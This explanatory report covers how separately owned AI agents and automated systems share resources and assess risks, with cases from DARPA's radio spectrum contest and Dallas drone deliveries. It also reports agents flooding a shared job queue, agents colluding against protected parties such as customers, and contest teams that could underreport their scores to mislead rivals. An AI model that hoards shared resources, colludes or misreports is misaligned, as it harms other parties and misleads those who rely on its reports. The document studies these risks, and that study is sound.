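# How separately owned AI systems share resources and assess risks together

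## What it means for separately owned AI systems to coordinate

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as booking, bidding, buying or steering, with little human supervision. Separately owned agents act for different people or organisations, none of which controls the others' systems. More and more of these agents draw on the same limited resources, such as radio spectrum, airspace, energy and computing capacity. Some also judge the same risks, such as fraud or market losses. They coordinate well when their actions fit together closely enough to avoid losses that none of their owners wanted. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research field around problems of this kind and distinguished it from AI alignment. The paper calls alignment a "vertical" problem, between a person and the machine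 that should serve that person, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, among several parties whose preferences all count.

Suppose a drug developer, an airline and an insurer rent time on the same computing cluster, which can run ten large jobs at once. Every evening each company's agent books slots for the night, and each company would like five. If all fifteen jobs run, they slow one another down so badly that few finish by morning. Each agent also reads the cluster's temperature and error logs and submits a probability that the cluster will fail overnight. The operator averages the three probabilities and postpones the night's work if the average is too high.

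The three companies are the principals, meaning the people or organisations that agents act for. The cluster, which has capacity for ten jobs, is a shared resource because each slot one agent takes leaves one fewer for the others. The booking is a mixed-motive situation because all three companies gain if the total stays at ten, but each would prefer that the other two give way. The averaged probability is a joint risk assessment, an estimate of a danger that combines data or judgements from several owners' systems. The estimate seems to involve no rivalry, since an accurate warning helps everyone. But the booking and the estimate can distort each other. For example, an agent with a small, flexible job might gain from overstating the danger if that deters the other two from using the cluster.

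Parties usually have mixed motives. Dafoe and colleagues place these between pure common interest, where whatever helps one party helps the rest, and pure conflict, where one party's gain is always another's loss. The great majority of the simplest games, with two players and two options each, contain some common interest. Adding a third player nearly always creates more common interest, because two of the three can usually gain by cooperating, even if only against the third.

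Overbooking like that in the example has already happened in a test. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. A single company ran the test, so agents can overwhelm a shared resource even without rivalry between owners.

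### Owner, model developer and governor

An agent's owner, the developer of its model, and whoever governs the place where it meets other agents can all be different parties. For example, a business that sets up an agent on HubSpot's Breeze platform decides what the agent is for, while HubSpot supplies the software around the model and OpenAI supplies the model. If the agent then does business on somebody else's marketplace, the marketplace's operator sets the terms. Those terms can cause disputes, as when Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent.

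*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Almost all of them relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Two rivals can therefore own separate agents, keep them strictly apart, and still rent the same model. They may never find out, because a company generally cannot see which model another company's agent runs on unless an agreement between them requires disclosure.

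This matters most for the second task in the cluster example. Suppose each agent misses one in ten impending failures. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same failure one time in a thousand. If all three companies rent the same model and give it the same logs and question, the figure could be close to one in ten. The operator would then see three low risk estimates and mistake their agreement for confirmation.

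Separately owned AI systems can make the same mistakes, even when they use different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents many shared mistakes among models from different developers. Agents with the same model can also behave differently if their instructions, data or surrounding software differ, but how differently has to be measured. In one Anthropic test, 30 agents with the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them gave a new branch of their code the same name, although they could have chosen any name. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in ordinary use, because their backgrounds will differ, but still much less than people facing the same situation.

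### Who sets the rules

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, offers a useful answer to the third question, about governance. It sorts deployments into tiers by the minimum common governance that binds the interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can inspect or stop any of them. The cluster would be an example if the three companies were instead departments of one firm with a common head of computing.

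Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a common environment and accept common rules, while each continues to govern its own agents. The rules have two layers: an agreement, which might cap each customer of the cluster at three slots, and infrastructure, such as booking software that rejects a fourth. The participants can write the rules together, or a mediating party such as a marketplace can set them as a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues compare this tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because an international framework connects them.

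Open environments have no central authority, so an agent that buys spare computing time from strangers over the internet has to verify what it can and distrust the rest. Some common rules may still emerge if enough participants adopt voluntary standards.

This report focuses on federated governance, the tier where owners have divergent interests but someone can write rules for all of them. Each tier has its own controls, described later with the other mechanisms. The boundaries between tiers are easier to cross than they look. For example, a company may think of a service desk built for human customers as an internal system, but once a customer sends an agent to the desk, an independently governed system has joined it.

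Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with industry that deliberate coordination among agents was still rare in mid-2026. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments or from older, narrower automated systems.

### Four ways to fail

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classify failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

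Miscoordination is a bad joint outcome among agents whose goals are the same or nearly the same. Two self-driving cars with different owners could miscoordinate even though both want to avoid a collision, which would harm them far more than either could gain by pushing ahead. Hammond and colleagues tested such a case by training one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers created the mismatch on purpose, these results are weak evidence of how often real cars would fail this way. They are still relevant to whether agents should run on different models, a question that arises in all the cases. Differences between models can make agents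 less likely to share a blind spot when they judge something together, but can also cause them to fail when they have to coordinate their movements.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome of a mixed-motive situation in which at least one party could have done better without anyone doing worse. War and lawsuits count, and so does the overloaded cluster. Even if no agent is hostile, the cluster stalls because each one books what its own principal asked for.

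Collusion is cooperation that ought not to happen because it benefits the agents' principals at the expense of others whom the rules protect. If the operator auctioned its slots and the three agents all kept their bids low, they would be colluding against the operator. Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they only watch and respond to what the others do. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will hold for AI agents, which can communicate in ways quite unlike human conversation. It can also be hard to attribute intent to collude to a simple trading algorithm, which is a problem for laws written with human conspirators in mind.

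A fourth failure, shared errors, concerns what agents judge to be true, whereas the first three concern what they do. The three agents on the cluster may be neither in conflict nor colluding, and still all misread the same rising temperature as harmless. Because Hammond and colleagues classify failures by incentives, they treat correlated failures as a risk factor, one of the conditions that can lead to the other failures. For joint risk assessment, it makes more sense to count shared errors as a separate failure, because better incentives would not fix them and agreement among the agents, which is welcome in the other cases, hides the problem.

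### Why repetition changes the incentives

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of how sensible individual choices lead to a bad joint result. In a version with just two of the companies, the airline and the insurer, each company's agent can either book a fair share of the cluster or overbook. The first number in each cell is the airline's payoff and the second is the insurer's.

| | Insurer: fair share | Insurer: overbook |
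|---|---|---|
| **Airline: fair share** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Airline: overbook** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the insurer takes a fair share, the airline gets 3 by also taking a fair share and 5 by overbooking. If the insurer overbooks, the airline gets 0 by taking a fair share and 1 by overbooking. The airline therefore gets more by overbooking whatever the insurer does, and the same is true for the insurer. So both overbook and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both took a fair share.

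The order of the payoffs makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, whatever their exact values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives this order as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (5 here), R is the reward for joint cooperation (3), P is the punishment for joint defection (1), and S is the payoff of the lone cooperator (0).

Now suppose the two agents meet every night, with no fixed last night. Each can follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger, which is to take a fair share until the other side overbooks once, then overbook every night after that. If *d* is the probability that there will be another night, mutual restraint is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*). Overbooking tonight brings 5 once and then 1 on every later night, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). With these payoffs, restraint is at least as good when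 *d* is one half or more, so cooperation can then be self-enforcing, without a contract or an authority.

In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row, and the players did not defect in every round. In comments on a draft of Flood's report, the mathematician John Nash described the grim rule and noted that it is an equilibrium when play goes on indefinitely, meaning neither side gains by abandoning it alone.

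Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Permanent overbooking is also an equilibrium, because if both agents overbook every night, neither can do better by changing its own behavior. The grim rule is fragile too, because a network fault that looks like overbooking would end cooperation permanently. Cooperation also fails if both agents know which night is the last. Neither can be punished for overbooking on that night, so both do it. They then have no future cooperation to lose by overbooking the night before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first night.

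Language models follow this reasoning to very different degrees. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play ten-round games with the payoffs in the table. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round one, stayed above 54% through round nine, and never cooperated in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size did, but cooperation also changed between releases from the same developer. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive releases. An owner who upgrades an agent's model may therefore change how the agent treats everyone else on the cluster, even if its instructions stay the same.

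Two agents with the same model seem likely to make matching choices, but they could both cooperate or both defect. Some decision theorists accept an argument that such agents should find cooperation easier, even in a single round. Each agent's choice is evidence of what its near copy will choose, so the realistic outcomes are 3 each or 1 each, and cooperation is the better of the two. However, Anthropic found that agents that could communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma settled on one strategy and then all defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

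Repeated play can also sustain cooperation at the expense of people outside the game. If "fair share" in the table becomes "keep the price high" and "overbook" becomes "undercut the rival", the same threat of retaliation that protected the cluster now keeps prices high. Each seller gets 3, but the money comes from customers, whom the table leaves out.

The first cases cover resources, including radio spectrum, airspace, and limited supplies that language-model agents use up in experiments. The next cases cover pricing, first in simulated markets and then among real landlords and petrol stations. The last cases cover judgement, from banks that train a fraud model together to financial firms that act on the same risk estimates. The rules and mechanisms for making cooperation work come after the cases because most of them address failures described there.

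## Radio networks that share spectrum without a fixed plan

Two nearby transmitters that use the same frequency at the same moment can interfere with each other. For about a century, regulators have mostly prevented this by assigning frequencies in advance. An exclusive licence protects its holder from interference, but few holders use all their frequencies all the time. Anyone may transmit in an unlicensed band, such as those used for Wi-Fi, so nobody can count on good service there. In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) opened a three-year contest called the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge. It tested a third arrangement, in which independently built networks divide the frequencies among themselves second by second.

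Thirty teams from five countries, including universities, defence companies, start-ups and hobbyists, signed up for DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, according to *Overview of the Colosseum* (Coleman, McKeever and colleagues, 2019). Each team built and controlled its own network. The software was much narrower than a modern language-model agent, but during matches it acted without human help for owners competing for money. Kurien (2018), in *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*, called the task "coordination without co-design". Kurien worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which built a practice opponent for the teams.

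### How a match worked

The matches took place in the Colosseum, a room-sized emulator with 128 radios. Cables carried the radios' signals to a machine that altered them as distance, buildings and movement would outdoors, so DARPA could use the same hardware to simulate soldiers in a city or firefighters around a wildfire. In a final-phase match, five teams had ten radios each, and all fifty often shared 20 MHz of spectrum.

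DARPA's equipment gave the radios data to deliver, such as voice calls, video and files. Each stream of data, or flow, had a minimum speed, a maximum delay and a point value.

One radio in each network, the gateway, had a wired link to the other teams' gateways. The networks used this link to exchange messages in a common format, the CIRN Interaction Language. (CIRN, short for "collaborative intelligent radio network", was DARPA's term for what each team built.) According to *SC2 CIL*, by Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues, a network had to announce the blocks of time and frequency it was about to occupy, and could add each transmitter's location and power. It also reported an estimate of its own score. Every team received every message, and radio interference could not block the messages because they travelled by wire.

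Each network then had to choose its frequencies, decide which flows to attempt, and schedule its own radios. *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (Shea, 2020) describes the software of GatorWings, the University of Florida team that Shea co-led. The software divided the spectrum into 40 channels and time into ten slots, which made 400 openings. With 100 flows to place in them, there were 100⁴⁰⁰ possible schedules. The software therefore handled the problem in stages, first picking channels, then estimating how many flows would fit, and finally drawing up a schedule.

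The company behind another team, Zylinium, described its method in Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020). Zylinium's gateway used the positions and plans that rivals had announced to predict how much interference each of its radios would receive on each channel. It combined these predictions with the radios' measurements and sent the radios a short list of the emptiest channels. In an earlier version, each radio chose its own channels, which scattered the network's transmissions across the band and left rivals no steady gap to use. With the list, Zylinium could use the same amount of spectrum and still leave usable gaps.

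DARPA's equipment checked every flow once a second. A flow earned points only after it had met its requirements for a set number of seconds in a row. One bad second restarted the count, so even a short collision could keep a flow from earning points for longer than the collision lasted.

### Beating a fixed plan

At the first qualifier, in December 2017, the best teams could share spectrum between two networks with little interference, but sharing among three remained difficult. DARPA (2017) explained that fewer strategies suit every network when more kinds of network are present. DARPA raised the maximum to five networks and 50 radios for the second qualifier a year later.

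Fifteen teams took part, and each network played 105 matches (DARPA, 2018). The top eight reached a deciding round, which *Jammers, wildfires and malls* (Hill, 2018) describes from the event. Each network first got a fixed 5 MHz share, and its score there became its baseline. DARPA then removed the boundaries, and each team had five attempts to win by beating its baseline while the four other networks also beat theirs. Six of the eight teams succeeded and received $750,000 each.

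The condition ruled out the easiest way to improve on a fixed share, which is to take part of another network's share. The networks instead had to use spectrum that would otherwise be wasted, such as frequencies that were idle in one share while another was full. Six teams did this among networks they had not designed. But a team needed to succeed only once in five attempts, so the result is weak evidence that open sharing would reliably beat a fixed plan.

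### Tying every score to the weakest network

In the contest's last year, DARPA set a scoring threshold for each match. In any second when at least one of the five networks was below the threshold, every team received the weakest network's points. Otherwise, each team kept its own points.

Suppose the threshold is 30 points. Network A can use 8, 4 or 2 MHz. Network E is badly placed and receives more interference the more spectrum A uses. The other three networks stay above the threshold whatever A does.

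| A's choice | Points A earns | Points E earns | A's score under DARPA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 MHz | 60 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 MHz | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 MHz | 32 | 31 | 32 |

If A kept the points it earned, 8 MHz would be its best choice and 2 MHz its worst. DARPA's rule reverses that order. A gives up almost half its own points to lift E over the threshold and ends up with 32 instead of 18.

Now suppose E moves to a better position and earns 20 more points in every row. E stays above the threshold even when A takes 8 MHz, so A's best choice is 8 MHz again. The rule protects the weakest network only up to the threshold, and above that the networks compete.

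Designers can also protect neighboring networks by making each agent count harm to them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's practice opponent gave that harm half the weight of harm to itself. In the example, this weighting would not restrain A, which would have to lose 28 points to give E 13.

Sharing the lowest score would also change the game between the airline and the insurer in the previous section. If both companies received the lower payoff in each cell, a company that overbooked alone would get 0 instead of 5, so it would have no reason to exploit the other. But joint overbooking would still be an equilibrium, because each company would get 1, and one that switched to a fair share by itself would get 0. The companies would still need some way to switch together.

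The reports could serve that purpose for radio networks because they showed which network needed help. Purdue University's *Adaptive Wireless Networks for Spectrally Efficient Communication* (2020) describes a network that monitored rivals' reported performance to raise the lowest score in each match. This was in the 2018 phase, when scoring already depended on the weakest team.

The rule can penalize networks for a fault they cannot repair. If one network is weak because its radio is poor, the other four lose points. In one practice match that Embedded Intelligence Research analysed, a single weak network seems to have held back the whole group. Later in the match, that network stopped reporting its score. Zylinium's software then stopped counting it as a participant, and expanded as soon as the other struggling networks passed the software's threshold.

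### Helpful below the threshold, aggressive above it

The best teams wrote software that switched between two behaviors. MarmotE, a team of current and former Vanderbilt researchers, always helped the network with the lowest reported score, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA spectrum challenge finale* (2019). It used full power and all the spectrum it could get when the other networks were above the threshold, and pulled back when they fell below it.

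Once a second, Zylinium's gateway checked the lowest reported score. Zylinium took more spectrum if that score was above 75% of the threshold and cut back if it fell below that mark, so it began to expand before the weakest network had reached the threshold. In one 20 MHz practice match, it went from 7 MHz to 17 MHz. While expanding, it avoided the frequencies of struggling networks and ignored requests from networks above the threshold. If Zylinium itself had the lowest score, it became as aggressive as possible, even if other networks were also struggling.

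The final took place in Los Angeles in October 2019. Ten teams entered, and elimination rounds reduced them to five. In these rounds a team's match scores counted, so it would hurt its own chances by pushing a weak neighbor under the threshold. But in the last round, teams earned prize points for their rank.

This weakened the protection. Suppose networks B, C and D in the example earn 45 points each. If A uses 2 MHz, it scores 32 and comes fourth. If it uses 8 MHz, all five teams score 18 and tie. If A cares only about rank, it prefers the tie, even though every other network then delivers less data or earns no more than before. E's users suffer most.

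Jameel, Mohamed and colleagues (2020), who competed for Purdue, wrote in *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* that no team could win simply by being greedy. That holds for match scores, but Embedded Intelligence Research thought that in the last round a team that jammed everyone else risked nothing worse than a draw. Its engineers had built a radio for precise, low-impact sharing, and realised late that they had made "a samurai sword for what was shaping up to be a gunfight". They added a mode meant to disrupt other teams by taking more spectrum than Zylinium needed.

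GatorWings beat MarmotE by one point and won $2 million, while MarmotE won $1 million (DARPA, 2019). Zylinium came third. MarmotE's leader, Peter Volgyesi, said that altruism had been essential for surviving the elimination rounds, but that competitive behavior was the winning strategy in the last round. The same teams and radios behaved differently within a single day because the scoring had changed.

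### How the networks decided

DARPA credited GatorWings with using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. But Shea reports that rivals changed their strategies so quickly in the last weeks that the learned policy could not keep up. The team switched to an expert system, which follows rules written by people. This is a practical difficulty with unfamiliar partners, because their software can change after an agent has learned to cooperate with it.

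Some winners also relied on a leader inside their own network. Boyarski and Leshem (2021) write in *Medium Access Control protocol for Collaborative Spectrum Learning in Wireless Networks* that GatorWings and Zylinium used leader election, in which a network's radios choose one among them to collect measurements and decide for the rest. But Zylinium's leader was always its gateway, so its radios did not elect one. Neither team's leader had any authority over rival networks.

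A leader can find a good plan for the whole network because it receives every radio's measurements. But sending those measurements uses airtime, and the network loses its coordinator if the leader moves out of range or is jammed. Boyarski and Leshem propose a protocol without a leader, in which radios bid for channels and time slots. The section on mechanisms discusses this method. Their protocol maximises the radios' total performance if all of them follow it, but that doesn't explain why a rival's radio would follow it.

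The contest gives only indirect evidence on whether building systems differently helps. In 2017, differences between networks made it harder to find a compatible plan. Zylinium later ran five copies of its network in the hardest scenario with an active incumbent, an existing radio system that the networks had to protect. All five copies passed the threshold. Copies have an advantage because they interpret the incumbent's on-and-off pattern the same way and stop transmitting at the same times. Without the same trial for five different networks, though, nobody can tell how much the similarity helped.

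### Why a team might misreport

During a match, a network knew its rivals' scores only from the estimates those rivals reported, so a network could gain by underreporting its score. Suppose network E is safely above the threshold but reports that it is below. MarmotE's software would use less spectrum, leaving more for E. DARPA calculated the official scores from the data that actually arrived, so E would keep everything it gained.

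Shea mentions "some" checks on whether teams reported their scores and spectrum use truthfully. Teams also had to pass tests before they could compete. In one test run, Zylinium's error was 17% within the blocks of spectrum it had announced, where the limit was 39%, and 5% outside them, where the limit was 17%. Once a team was above the threshold, it no longer had to report its true score, so a leading team could hide the size of its lead.

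Rivals could check some reports with their own sensors, which would detect a network transmitting on frequencies it had not announced. The sensors could not show whether that network's video had arrived on time, so false scores were harder to catch. Some reports were wrong without any sign of deceit. Zylinium found that certain teams gave incorrect positions, which made their radios seem extremely far away, so it capped all distances at 5,000 metres to limit the damage.

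It is also uncertain how much the reports helped. Stojadinovic and colleagues point out that DARPA never measured this, because its emulator could not switch the common language off. They ran a simpler test in which pairs of radios picked among 32 channels at random. With announcements switched on, a pair that saw two others on its channel transmitted with a probability of one third. Total throughput rose by about 5% with eight pairs and by over 12% with 40. Better software could raise throughput further, because these radios could only hold off transmitting, not move to an empty channel. But they also announced their plans truthfully, and false announcements would reduce the benefit.

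### From the contest to commercial networks

The RCR Wireless article *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* reported from the final that competitors had fitted 3.5 times more signals into the spectrum than static or coarse sharing allows. But in selected matches from the last two practice rounds, Jameel and colleagues found that Purdue's radios failed to decode 33% and 27% of the data frames they detected.

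The larger doubt is about incentives. DARPA paid teams to care about their weakest neighbor, but a phone company earns nothing when a rival's calls go through and may gain customers when they fail. Its position is closer to that of a team in the last round of the final, which could benefit from a rival's loss. Commercial rivals would therefore have less reason than the teams did to help one another, and more reason to understate how well they were doing.

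A regulator could try to recreate DARPA's rule, for example by letting a company use extra spectrum only while every neighbor has a minimum level of service. The regulator would then need trustworthy measurements of that service. DARPA had them because its own equipment generated and counted the traffic, but a company's traffic is private. Shea lists incentives, enforcement, privacy and security among the problems the contest left unsolved. Delivery-drone companies, covered next, face similar questions in airspace.

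In the United States, commercial sharing has relied on more central control. The Citizens Broadband Radio Service divides users of the 3.5 GHz band into three tiers, with military radars first, companies that bought priority rights second, and everyone else last. A central system manages access, so sharing does not depend on rivals' goodwill. But according to Shea, the system works on a timescale of about a day and with fixed 10 MHz channels, whereas the contest's networks adjusted within seconds.

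Researchers have kept using what DARPA built. The Colosseum moved to Northeastern University. At another site, Seskar and Raychaudhuri helped build a test framework whose messages are based on the contest's common language.

More recent work has tried to avoid messages between networks. Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing*, trained radars with different learning algorithms to share 100 MHz. Each radar saw which frequencies were busy and chose where to transmit and how widely. It gained reward for collision-free bandwidth and lost reward for overlapping with others. If one radar moved into frequencies that another had just used, only the radar that moved in received the full penalty, which gave the other something like a temporary property right. In five test environments with several learning radars, the researchers' own method earned the highest average reward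 among the main methods compared and kept collisions low.

These radars had different algorithms and no common language, but Elliott and colleagues gave them all the same reward function, with a heavy penalty for interference. Separate owners would each write their own reward function, and an owner who left out the penalty could take more spectrum, leaving less for the others.

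## Delivery drones from rival companies in the same airspace

In the suburbs of Dallas, Texas, competing delivery companies fly drones through the same low airspace, and their planning software keeps the drones apart without a human controller. Each company's software shares its planned flights with the others' software and changes its own plan if two flights would overlap. The companies settle each flight before take-off, unlike the networks in the radio contest, which adjusted to one another while transmitting. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2024) first authorised this arrangement in July 2024, for Zipline and Wing.

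The companies have better reasons to cooperate than rival phone networks do. A collision could destroy both drones and injure someone on the ground. Each company also needs the FAA's permission to fly drones beyond visual line of sight (out of the pilot's view). According to Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, the FAA added collisions between drones to the risks in its safety policy in 2023, which gave companies with overlapping routes a reason to agree on a method for avoiding them.

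That method consists of fixed rules from ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), known as F3548-21. A program can follow them without machine learning. Each company's route planner could still use AI, but Wing (2025) and its competitor Flytrex describe their planning only as automatic and do not say how much of it is learned. Peachey (2026) reported in *Flytrex deploys AI-powered drone delivery infrastructure in Dallas* that Flytrex had begun to deploy predictive AI in the area, but this was months after the flights behind the results below. The case is therefore better evidence about rules for automated systems with different owners than about the abilities of AI agents.

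### One flight, step by step

Suppose a customer orders dinner from Flytrex, and the drone's route crosses one that a Wing drone is about to fly. The times and heights in this example are invented.

1. **Describing the flight.** Flytrex's software turns the route into an "operational intent", which is a set of blocks of airspace. Each block has an outline, a floor, a ceiling, a start time and an end time.
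2. **Finding other plans.** The software asks a shared directory which plans touch the same area at about the same time. The directory holds only a rough entry for each plan and the address of the company that manages it. Flytrex's software then contacts Wing's software, which sends back the exact blocks and the plan's current version number.
3. **Checking for overlap.** Two plans conflict only if their blocks share both space and time.
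4. **Replanning.** If there is a conflict, Flytrex's software can delay the flight, change its height or choose another route.
5. **Publishing.** The software files the new plan with the directory and attaches the version number of every other relevant plan. If the directory accepts the filing, Flytrex's software notifies the companies that subscribe to updates for that area.

At the point where the two routes cross, the plans look like this:

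| Plan | Height | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Wing, already accepted | 150–250 feet | 12:03–12:06 |
| Flytrex, first draft | 200–300 feet | 12:02–12:05 |
| Flytrex, second draft | 200–300 feet | 12:07–12:10 |

Flytrex's first draft plan conflicts with Wing's plan between 200 and 250 feet from 12:03 to 12:05. A five-minute delay removes the conflict, as would keeping the original times and flying above 250 feet.

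The version numbers prevent a company from planning around old information. If Wing moves its flight while Flytrex is replanning, Wing's plan gets a new number. The directory then rejects Flytrex's filing, and Flytrex's software has to check the current plans again. In a similar case, the InterUSS test suite, which US providers must pass, files an overlapping plan without the other plan's number. It then checks that the directory rejects the filing and lists the missing plan.

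But the directory checks only that Flytrex has seen Wing's plan. Flytrex's software has to work out whether the blocks overlap, so a faulty or dishonest planner could attach the right number and still file a conflicting plan. Wing's software could detect the overlap when the notification arrived, but the system depends mainly on testing providers before they join and on the agreement they sign.

Drones also have to stay inside their blocks. The standard lets companies request the position of a drone that has strayed, but the FAA's plan for Dallas in late 2023 left this service out at first. CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), an FAA-funded study, shows why the service could matter. During test flights in Alaska, high winds pushed a fixed-wing drone out of its block. Because of user and software errors, some plans also overlapped even after the software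 had separated them, so the pilots relied on radio calls and different altitudes for safety.

The size of the blocks affects how many flights fit. If Wing had reserved its whole route as one block until 12:12, Flytrex would have had to wait ten minutes instead of five. CNA simulated heavy traffic under the rule that gives priority to the first plan filed. Splitting longer flights into three blocks reduced the share of cancelled flights by an average of 35%. The share of replanned flights rose by 63%, partly because flights that would otherwise have been cancelled could go later.

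Companies can use different planners under this standard, as long as the planners exchange plans in the same format and apply the same checks. Differences in software cause problems in areas the common format doesn't cover. In CNA's trial, unexpected messages from outside systems caused errors in the software that resolved conflicts, and the team lost its data from two scenarios.

### What the companies report

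Flytrex and Wing began coordinating daily flights near Dallas in May 2025. *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026), which carries Flytrex's announcement of the results, reports that the two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace around Little Elm and Wylie in January and February 2026. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days, with more than ten hours of overlap a day, and reported no airspace conflicts. In Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles from the center of Flytrex's operations. Seventeen service providers and operators belonged to the national programme in January 2026.

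These figures come from the companies, which have an interest in showing that the system works. Even if they are right, 8,000 deliveries are too few to show that conflicts are extremely rare. If each delivery carried the same independent risk, 8,000 deliveries without a conflict would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a conflict rate as high as about one in 2,700. The announcement also leaves out how many flights the software delayed, rerouted or cancelled, and which company gave way.

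Reinaldo Negron, who runs traffic management at Wing, gives a larger figure. In *Scaling up drone operations*, an article from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control organisations, he puts overlapping flights in the United States at 100,000 a month. According to the same article, the system handled 500,000 flights of all kinds in the first five months of 2026, which also averages 100,000 a month. Negron's figure therefore seems to count nearly every flight as overlapping, so it is a poor measure of how often two drones needed the same space.

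It is also unclear how much people contributed to the coordination. Wing and Flytrex say their software adjusts flights without manual coordination between the companies, but CNA wrote that operators in Dallas resolved conflicts manually, case by case. The accounts may describe different periods, because CNA's project began eight months before Flytrex and Wing started coordinating.

### Who gives way

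In the example, Flytrex's customer waits because Wing filed first. Both companies want to avoid a collision, but each would prefer the other to take the delay. Deciding who yields is therefore a mixed-motive situation, even though the companies' interests in safety are almost the same.

The FAA started by giving every flight in Dallas the same priority, according to its *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation* (2023). When flights have equal priority, a plan filed later has to fit around one filed earlier, which CNA calls "first filed, first served".

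*Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* (2021) points out that the rule disadvantages operators who can plan only a short time ahead. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites research in which some fleets were delayed more than others depending on when they filed. A parcel company may know its flights hours ahead, but a restaurant delivery company learns of a flight when a customer orders. CNA's simulations assumed that operators would file half of parcel flights at least an hour before departure and would file food flights no more than 30 minutes before.

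It is less clear that the rule favours large operators. Size gives a company no priority, so a large company benefits only if it can file earlier or more often. *FairFly* (2020) predicts that, without an explicit fairness mechanism, smaller operators will be discouraged from using drones. Since the FAA describes the airspace as free for all, a company might also reserve more than it expects to use, as the agents did on the computing cluster, unless the providers' agreement prevents this.

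### Fairness rules and a lottery

Researchers have proposed several replacements, which rest on different ideas of fairness. Suppose three possible schedules give a large and a small operator these benefits:

| Schedule | Large operator | Small operator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| B | 90 | 12 | 102 |
| C | 40 | 13 | 53 |

Schedule A has the highest total. An egalitarian rule selects C, because the worst-off operator gets more under C than under any other schedule, much as DARPA's scoring protected the weakest radio network. Proportional fairness compares percentage changes and selects B. Moving from B to A would raise the large operator's benefit by 11% but cut the small operator's by 17%, and moving from B to C would raise the small operator's benefit by 8% but cut the large operator's by 56%. *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management* discusses both rules, as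 well as auctions, and concludes that the regulator has to choose which kind of fairness to pursue.

A company's past delays could also count in its favour. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) suggests updating each aircraft's priority between flights according to how far it has already had to deviate. The researchers had not yet tested this.

CNA tested a lottery in which its software grouped flights by hour of departure and, five minutes before each hour, drew a random order in which to schedule them. Filing three hours ahead then gave no advantage over filing shortly before the draw. But an operator that filed during the hour in which it wanted to fly had to wait for the next hour, which is a serious problem for hot food deliveries. In the live trials, operators waited an average of 36 to 39 minutes for a final schedule under the lottery, compared with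 9 to 12 minutes in the matching trials under first filed, first served.

In simulations with 250 flights a day, the lottery cut the share of cancelled flights by 84%. The detailed results in CNA's report show an 86% increase in the share of replanned flights, but the lessons at the end describe a decrease. The lottery seems to have allowed more flights to go ahead, but it may also have led to more changes. CNA did not show that the lottery would shift delays from small companies to large ones.

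### Priority for emergencies

Some flights should take priority over any delivery. CNA tested four priority levels, with emergencies such as search and rescue at the top and parcels and routine data collection at the bottom. In its 250-flight simulations, these levels reduced cancellations among high-priority flights by 91% but raised total cancellations by about 16%, because most flights were ordinary deliveries that had to give way.

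On the last day of the Alaska trial, pilots could choose when to file and fly. The pilot playing the commercial operator had to replan constantly as higher-priority flights came in. Frustrated, the pilot combined several deliveries into one flight, which went outside the blocks the software had approved. This was only one pilot on one day, but it suggests that a priority rule can weaken safety if it leaves some operators with almost no usable slots.

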